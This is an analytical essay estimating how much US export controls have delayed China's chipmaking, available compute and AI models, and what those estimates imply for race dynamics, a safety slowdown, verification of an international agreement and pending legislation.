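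If SMIC had stayed four years behind without the controls, it would have reached 5 nm in 2024. The delay so far would be one or two years, and it would keep growing for as long as SMIC stays at its current level. Hutcheson's observation that Chinese companies were two generations behind for a decade supports assuming a constant lag.

Without the controls, SMIC might have caught up or fallen further behind. In Miller's scenario it catches up, which makes the estimated delay longer. But each new process has been harder to develop than the last, and GlobalFoundries, a US-based foundry that could buy EUV machines, gave up on 7 nm in 2018. If SMIC would have fallen six years behind anyway, the controls did not delay it in reaching 5 nm.

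Even the four-year lag at 14 nm may be partly due to American policy. Miller notes that the United States had controlled exports of chipmaking equipment for decades, and Sullivan described the old aim as staying a couple of generations ahead. If analysts also assumed that those older rules had never existed, they would estimate a longer delay.

These dates also don't distinguish a foundry with poor yields and few wafers from one that makes millions of chips. The delay in producing large volumes is probably longer than the delay in reaching each process.

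Supporters of the controls disagree about whether China's hardware gap is growing or shrinking. A month after Feith told senators that China's chips were falling further behind, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, argued that older chipmaking equipment was helping China narrow the gap. They still thought the controls had slowed China. These two views are compatible, because China can be catching up and still be further behind than it would have been without the controls.

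### The chips China could have bought

Without the ban on chip sales, Chinese companies could have kept buying AI chips from Nvidia and would not have needed SMIC. The delay in available compute can therefore be much shorter or longer than the delay in manufacturing.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found a 23.6-fold gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one that American rules let China buy before Washington agreed to export the H200. If chips improve by 68.7% a year, that gap amounts to a delay of about six years (ln 23.6 / ln 1.687). The controls caused all of this delay, since Nvidia would have sold China its best chip without them.

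Chinese companies can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, or by smuggling or renting better ones, and the added cost gives another estimate of the delay. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies around 60% more than it would without sanctions. A fixed budget would therefore buy 1/1.6, or about 63%, of the compute it would have bought without sanctions. A company whose compute grows 1.7- to 2.3-fold a year would need seven to eleven months to make up the difference.

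That calculation assumes that money is what limits Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had "never been the problem" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. If he was right, a price comparison understates the delay for a company like his.

Nvidia's sales allow a more direct estimate. According to McGuire, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If China had kept buying the same share of Nvidia's computing power from 2022 onwards, those purchases would have matched its actual current stock at some earlier date. The delay is the time between that date and now.

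Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. For 2026, Chinese designers add about 1.1 million, and the suspicious server trade that Nanos and colleagues identified might add 0.4 million.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
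| China's stock (H100-equivalents) | 2 million | 3.5 million |
| Nvidia's sales since 2022 needed for China's share to match it | 8 to 10 million | 14 to 17.5 million |
| When Nvidia's sales passed that total | May to July 2025 | December 2025 to February 2026 |
| Delay | 6 to 8 months | 10 to 13 months |

Smuggling makes the 2025 result very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled compute runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The delay is eight to ten months at the low end of that range, and less than four months, possibly zero, at the high end. The result depends just as much on the share of Nvidia's sales that China is assumed to have had without the controls. American cloud companies increased their spending greatly after 2022, so that share might have fallen even without them. Assuming a share of 15% reduces the delay at the end of 2025 to under two months.

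Counting rented chips would shorten these delays, and counting the chips China would have made for itself without controls would lengthen them. The controls caused only part of the 2026 figure, because Beijing also restricted imports itself. In January 2026 it told its agents to block H200 imports, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*.

A national total also does not show how compute is distributed. Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, partly because state-owned companies have run their data centres badly. He suggests that the controls may have led such companies to buy chips for political reasons, though he calls the evidence weak. But DeepSeek had to restrict access to its models in early 2025, presumably because it lacked chips. A leading laboratory's delay could therefore be longer than the country's.

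### The argument that the controls speed China up

Many critics accept that the controls slowed China at first but expect it to gain more later, because cutting off foreign suppliers gave Chinese suppliers the customers they had long lacked. In 2018 the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* published a series on 35 "chokepoint" technologies that China had to import. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* reports that Chinese companies caused many of these dependencies themselves by preferring trusted foreign suppliers to untested domestic ones. Without customers, a domestic supplier earns little to spend on research and gets little feedback on its products.

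ITIF opposes the ban on chip sales because, it says, the ban gives Chinese companies a larger market and a stronger incentive to become self-reliant. Huawei has gained the most because it can expand research and production without foreign competition, according to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies working towards self-sufficiency of over 70%, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have "clearly accelerated" the drive for self-reliance.

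This argument is about growth rates, so its force depends on how large the initial loss was. Suppose the controls cut China's output by a factor q at the start but raise its annual growth factor from h₀ to h₁. Output returns to the path it would have followed after T years:

T = ln q / (ln h₁ − ln h₀)

If the controls halve China's output but raise its growth from 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold a year, China needs about six years to catch up with where it would have been without them, and is ahead after that. If they cut output tenfold, catching up takes 21 years with the same increase in growth. In Miller's scenario, where SMIC would have been second only to TSMC without the controls, the initial loss is very large.

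ITIF's main example fits a delay better than a speed-up. Huawei had to move production of its 2019 chip, the Ascend 910, from TSMC to mainland China, which took two years. By 2022 it had a successor that ITIF calls a slight improvement, while Nvidia's flagship became about three times as fast between 2020 and 2022. ITIF also quotes Jensen Huang as saying, "China is right behind us," but that describes how far China lags, not how much the controls delayed it.

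*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, September 2026) bases its claim on Morgan Stanley data, reported by the South China Morning Post, on 229 companies that listed on the Star Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology firms. Stock listings can show that investors will pay for Chinese substitutes, but they are poor evidence that the controls caused this, because they leave out companies that failed before listing. The Star Market also opened only in July 2019, two months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, so there are no earlier listings to compare.

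*The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) concludes that the controls did not slow China's rise. It draws on a European Commission study, which found that American chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36%, while China's share of the global chip industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. But that share includes older types of chip, which BIS never tried to stop China from making, and the increase is measured from 2017, before the recent controls.

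The protected market may also be smaller than the argument suggests. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) models a complete end to the chip trade between the United States and China. In the model, American companies lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, but mainland Chinese companies gain only $9 billion, while South Korean companies gain $21 billion. Huawei probably gets a larger share of the AI chip market than these figures imply, because South Korea has no close substitute for Nvidia's processors.

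ITIF opposes the chip ban but supports the restrictions on EUV and other advanced tools, writing that it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Its case against the ban is therefore compatible with Miller's view that the limits on tools slowed China.

### China's older drive for self-reliance

Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to replace foreign chips anyway. The Chinese government issued a national chip policy in 2014 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). A year later it introduced Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed to reduce reliance on foreign technology, including semiconductors (Rhodium Group, *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*). FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, concluded in 2025 that Xi Jinping's demand for self-reliance is not a response to American policy.

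The sizes of the state funds mostly support them. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. If the third had also been 47% larger than its predecessor, it would have been about 300 billion yuan instead of 344 billion. By this crude comparison, the extra funding after 2022 was about $6 billion. Three funds are too few to establish a trend, and the second fund, set up in 2019, may have been partly a reaction to the measures against Huawei.

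This reply is weaker for private buyers. Four years after Beijing's 2014 policy, Chinese companies still preferred foreign components, and Nvidia still dominated the AI chip market when the US issued its October 2022 rules. The government wanted self-reliance before the controls, but Chinese companies had less reason to cooperate.

Open trade can build up competitors too. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes how Tesla helped its Chinese suppliers grow larger and more sophisticated, and how those suppliers then sold to its rivals. Most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly moved to competitors. CSIS does not claim that export controls would have stopped China's electric car industry. Tesla's experience shows that free sales do not guarantee lasting dependence, although Nvidia's 90% share suggests that AI chips had not followed the same pattern by 2022.

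Beijing's refusal of the H200 is stronger evidence for defenders of the controls, because it means American controls are no longer the only thing protecting Huawei. In November 2026, Emily Harding of CSIS said some policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back China's own industry (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*).

### What the firm-level studies measure

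Economists have tested one part of this dispute, whether American restrictions make Chinese companies do more research. Most of them use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted companies, before and after the listing, and attribute any extra change in the listed companies to the listing.

Studies disagree on whether being placed on the U.S. Entity List leads Chinese companies to do more R&D. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listing raised R&D intensity (research spending relative to company size) by 16.58% in the following year, partly because of government subsidies. The effect was larger in state-owned companies. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found increases in both R&D and patent applications between 2017 and 2022, mainly among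 companies facing strong competition or high costs. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched companies in data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in R&D spending or intensity.

Taken at face value, the 16.58% means a company would do seven years' work in six if technical progress depended only on research spending. The company would recover about one year of delay every six years, which is slow compared with a delay of one or two years that may still be growing.

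The true gain could well be smaller. R&D intensity rises when sales fall, even if a company does no extra research, and losing American suppliers can reduce sales. Subsidies can also encourage companies to relabel ordinary spending as research. But a company that isn't on the list may increase its own research because it fears being added, which would hide part of the effect.

American restrictions also affected the flow of knowledge into China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in restricted and unrestricted fields, and finds that American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted ones. Chinese companies that focused on the American market also seem to have filed fewer patents overseas, perhaps because a shrinking market gave them less reason to innovate. This would weaken the argument that restrictions speed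 up Chinese innovation.

None of these studies estimates a delay in years. They measure research spending and patents across many industries, and the studies of listed companies that state the dates they cover end in 2022, too early to capture the effects of that October's rules. A company's patents can also increase without any increase in the number of working AI chips it makes.

### How far a number can be defended

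A delay of one to two years in reaching 5 nm is the most defensible figure for manufacturing, because it assumes only that SMIC would have stayed as far behind TSMC as before. Miller's scenario could raise the delay to five or six years, but it assumes that SMIC would have used EUV better than Intel did. For available compute, a delay of about half a year by the end of 2025 and a year by the end of 2026 is reasonable, provided China would have kept its old share of Nvidia's sales. The delay in China's own output of AI chips is much harder to estimate, because it depends on whether Huawei would have left TSMC at all.

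Nobody has shown that the controls have already sped China up overall, although they have probably helped some Chinese suppliers. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. That conclusion is compatible with all of these figures.

Better data would improve the compute estimate more easily than the manufacturing one, because investigators could in principle trace smuggled and remotely accessed chips but could not establish what SMIC would have done with a machine it never received. So little is known about smuggling and remote access that ChinaTalk is confident in its count of China's compute only to within an order of magnitude.

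## What the estimates imply for AI race and governance planning

The controls have probably delayed the growth of China's available compute by about a year, and its chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years. Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months. People who plan around "the American lead" often don't say which of these they mean, and a lead of six months supports very different policies from a lead of four years.

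### How far behind Chinese models are

David Sacks said in 2025 that China's models were only three to six months behind, though he thought the country was at most two years behind in chip design. Later estimates of the gap in models range from two to nine months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months in about spring 2026, down from an earlier 12 to 14 months. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a conference in July 2026 that the US lead averaged six to nine months (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Mozilla's September estimate of four months covered only open-weight models.

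Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI differ partly because they compare different models. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, which analysts can use to match models by date. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, so a comparison of public models would omit it and make the gap look too small. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have also begun to keep their best models private, which makes the gap look too large if analysts count only open-weight models.

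China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. If both countries' models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores will be close even when one model is far better at harder work.

The gap will grow, according to forecasts from November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia's chips and limits on copying American models could widen the gap through 2027. Nine months would be more than double Mozilla's estimate, but it is also the top of the range that Chhabra gave for July. To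 tell whether China had fallen further behind, we would need to compare models on the same index at both dates.

### Why years of compute become months

A lab's results depend on how many chips it has and how much it gets out of each one. Better training methods let labs get more out of each chip every year, and a lab that is behind can adopt many of these methods without owning more chips.

Suppose the leading American lab's compute grows 2.3-fold a year and its methods become three times as efficient (the threefold figure is only an illustration). Its effective compute then grows 6.9-fold a year. A Chinese lab with a third of the chips and equally good methods would be behind by:

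ln 3 / ln 6.9 ≈ 0.57 years, or 7 months

The same lab would be 16 months behind if we count only chips. If its methods were also a year out of date, it would be 14 months behind in effective compute. Whether the lag is years or months therefore depends largely on how quickly Chinese labs learn what American labs know.

The example gives the Chinese lab a third of its rival's chips, although China as a whole has a sixth or a seventh of the American total. A lab can do this because a training run needs only one large group of chips. CSIS estimated that the largest American run used about 100,000 chips, or about 2% of the number it expected China to have by the end of 2025. Many of China's chips were H20s, though, and it would take more than 600,000 H20s to equal the processing power of 100,000 H100s.

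CSIS expects this approach to fail eventually. Experts it cites think a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030, and assembling that many from smuggled, modified and domestic chips is harder than assembling 100,000.

Chinese labs also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. This costs far less than working out how to produce such answers independently. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Chhabra said that nearly all of China's leading labs were distilling American models and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week. Without distillation, he said, the American lead could have been 12 to 18 months.

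By that estimate, distillation is worth six to nine months, as much as the whole remaining gap. Chhabra gave no calculation, and Anthropic wants Washington to act against the practice. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports that analysts do not consider distillation the only explanation and points to how efficiently Chinese labs use their chips. Anthropic replies that efficiency cannot replace compute, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements. Distillation also helps a lab approach the model it is copying but does little to help it overtake that model.

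Chinese labs also get help from chips abroad and from rivals' results. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. A lab that sees a rival succeed can skip many failed experiments. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also lists espionage, returning researchers, training exercises bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models as research assistants.

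Asia Society doubts that limiting compute can preserve a US lead in AI models, because the gap between US and Chinese models shrank while the US tightened export controls. But that gap measures how far Chinese labs lag behind, not how much the controls delayed them. Without the controls, Chinese labs might have caught up or pulled ahead.

A February 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more useful evidence. He told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones at or near the frontier, and that it would need far more chips to stay there. By October 2026, China Daily reported that a wider group of Chinese developers was matching DeepSeek's advances. Either these labs got the chips, partly by renting and smuggling, or they needed fewer than Amodei thought.

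### What a shortage of chips still limits

A lab trains a model once, but it needs more compute for every person who uses the model. Tao cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. If China has about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, not counting rented chips, that is one for every 200 users, even if labs use none of them for training.

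The shortage matters even more for agents, which work for long periods on their own. If two countries had equally good models, the one with six times the compute could run about six times as many agents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses", 10 million of them working on military strategy and another 10 million on drone manufacture. A rival with no lag in model quality but a sixth of the compute would have about 17 million in total.

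Experiments compete for the same chips. Anthropic says executives at leading Chinese labs name lack of compute as a main limit on their progress and blame export controls for it.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, told the state-run Global Times that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last "for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. But he thought China could match or beat the United States in making practical AI cheap and widely available. His first prediction is more credible, since a state newspaper has little reason to exaggerate an American lead. The second depends on domestic chips, which another analyst in the article said could already handle many inference tasks.

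### The argument that the lead is a limited window

Anthropic expects AI to be transforming economies and military power by 2028. The company argues that it "may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops distillation. China would then match American models from 2028 in 2029 or 2030. If the United States does not act, Anthropic expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind.

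The target is plausible on Anthropic's own numbers. Chhabra estimates that ending distillation would give 12 to 18 months. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, enforcement halves China's available compute in 2027, which adds about four months if effective compute grows 6.9-fold a year. The total is 16 to 22 months.

Most of the gain would come from protecting models rather than withholding chips. This fits poorly with Chhabra's (2025) Senate testimony that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap. He may have meant that officials can block chip shipments more reliably than the queries used to distill models. Anthropic notes that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so the two effects overlap and the total gain could be smaller.

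The value of a lead of a year or two depends on whether AI speeds up AI research. Suppose AI triples the speed of research at the leading lab, and a rival six months behind gets the same boost when it reaches the same point. By then, the leader has made progress that would previously have taken 18 months. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in capability between the two labs' models has tripled. If the rival has too few chips to use the boost fully, it falls more than six months behind.

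In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that he believes this process began around the summer of 2026. Rhodium Group says the fundamental question in the debate is whether fully automated AI research would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. If the effects are gradual, the window and a few extra months matter much less.

Long estimates of the chip lag make the argument less urgent because, if Huawei stays three to four years behind until 2030, the United States will keep its advantage in chips until at least 2028 unless Washington gives it up. After that, the advantage could narrow, as it does in Rhodium's scenarios where Chinese production grows quickly.

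A larger US lead also has dangers. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the United States would lead in, by how much and for how long, since a better benchmark score is not a military advantage until someone can use the capability against the other side's defences. He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. Anthropic sees danger in a close race, which it predicts would push companies to release models before testing them properly. Both dangers could be real, and the further behind China is estimated to be, the stronger Bauschard's worry becomes relative to Anthropic's.

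### How much time a lead can buy for safety

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with China. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to Bauschard, Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pass them.

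A simple model shows when that limit applies. Let L be the American lead in months, p the fraction of its normal pace at which the United States continues, and c the same fraction for China. China draws level after L / (c − p) months. By then, the slowdown has delayed American progress by D months:

D = L × (1 − p) / (c − p)

If China keeps its full pace, c is 1 and D equals L, as Amodei says, no matter how much the United States slows down. If China slows too, the same lead gives the United States more time. The table assumes that the United States goes at half speed.

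| American lead in models | Time gained if China keeps its full pace | Time gained if China slows to three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months |

The US lead in models is now six to nine months at most, so the United States could not gain even one of Amodei's extra years by slowing down alone. It could gain 12 to 18 months if China slowed by a quarter. An 18-month lead would give it a year without any Chinese slowdown, so the case for slowing China is strongest when the lead is short.

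China might slow down even without new controls if American labs hold back. If Chinese labs get much of their progress from American models, they will have less to copy, and c will fall along with p. If their progress comes from their own chips, talent and data, c will stay near 1. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore argue that planners should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down, not how many months it is now. Two countries could both trail by seven months today, one because it copies and the other because it started later, and only the second would overtake during a pause.

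The model also explains why Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), plans to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also proposes a legal speed limit to prevent fully automated AI research. Limits on rented chips could affect China's pace during a slowdown that began in 2027, but the effects of new limits on chipmaking tools would mostly come too late.

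### Huang's case for selling

Jensen Huang argues that the controls give up influence and speed up China's efforts to replace American chips. In remarks prepared for Congress on 1 December 2026, he said that without American suppliers, Huawei would have a protected market in which to build scale, technology and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*.

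Selling chips to China gives the US leverage only while China cannot replace them. If China needs only two or three more years to make enough good chips, its dependence on Nvidia will end soon whatever the US does. If it needs ten, the dependence could last, but a ban would also keep China short of compute for ten years. A longer estimate therefore raises the value of both selling chips, which Huang favors, and banning their sale, which he opposes.

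The date of transformative AI matters more to this dispute than the chip lag. If Anthropic is right about 2028, the benefit of denying China compute now outweighs the harm of a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. If AI develops gradually over decades, as Huang's view implies, a year's delay matters less and the long-term market position of Nvidia and Huawei matters more.

Chip sales also give the United States leverage only if Beijing accepts dependence on American chips. Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s its American licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on the chip in the first half of its financial year. Anthropic argued in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that chip exports would not turn the Chinese government away from self-reliance. Its 2028 paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who badly wanted American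 chips and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's own industry. If that executive is right, sales would give China more compute without making it more dependent.

The comparison with 5G is weak for the next few years. Huawei won its position in telecoms by selling equipment abroad, but in 2026 it did not have enough AI chips for its Chinese customers. The comparison could get stronger after 2028 if Chinese memory production grows as quickly as Epoch AI expects.

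### Which lag matters for which decision

| Decision | Most useful measure | Estimate for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for a Chinese lab to match the next frontier training run | Compute that one lab can use in a single run | Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is 2.2 years behind the largest; rented chips may allow more |
| Planning for competition in AI services or large numbers of agents | Available compute | A sixth or a seventh of the American total in 2027, about two years behind |
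| Slowing American development | Gap between models, and China's pace during the slowdown | Two to nine months; the pace is unknown |
| Negotiating an international agreement | Gap between models, compared with the time needed to detect cheating | Two to nine months, against one to two years |
| Setting limits on chip sales | Delay in available compute | About a year |
| Setting limits on chipmaking tools | Delay in manufacturing | One to two years at 5 nm, and growing |

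An international agreement is the hardest case. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. CSIS suggests that China could hide large clusters at industrial sites that already use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, and that the United States might discover major Chinese advances one to two years late. With a delay that long, a lead of six to nine months would be gone before the United States discovered the advances.

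Uncertainty about smuggling makes verification even harder. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips differ by enough chips for 13 training runs of 100,000 H100s each. An agreement would need an accurate chip count much more than a better estimate of how many years Huawei is behind.

### How long a rule should last

Two bills before Congress in 2026 would affect different parts of the lag. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China, which would affect the compute available there. The MATCH Act would ban ASML's sales and servicing in China, which would affect chip manufacturing.

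Suppose Congress froze the limit on chip sales for eighteen months. Nvidia's fastest chips get 68.7% faster each year, so they would be about 2.2 times as fast by the end of the freeze. Chinese labs could also have passed today's best American models by then, because eighteen months is at least twice the current gap between American and Chinese models. Lawmakers would need to decide again with new estimates. A short term with a compulsory review suits such a rule, because chip sales affect available compute within months.

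The same eighteen-month term would be too short for the MATCH Act. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, so a ban on new machines lasting eighteen months could affect at most ten months of Huawei's output. Once the ban ended, SMIC could buy the machines it had missed. The ban on servicing would have an effect sooner, as machines broke down. A limit on tools has most of its effect over several years, so lawmakers could tie its review to an event, such as the first working chips from a Chinese EUV machine, instead of a date.

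Slow legislation also gives buyers time to stockpile. One month's notice of the December 2024 controls was enough for Chinese firms to stockpile memory, and a bill can spend a year or more in Congress. BIS can move faster, as it did when it issued a rule on rented compute in November, after the House had passed a bill on the same subject in January.

Amodei called the two pending bills "a good first step" in 2026, and in July Seth reported that Congress was preparing new restrictions on both chips and chipmaking equipment. At the end of November, Representative Michael McCaul said he expected support from both parties for chip legislation in the next Congress, which suggests that neither bill had become law. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
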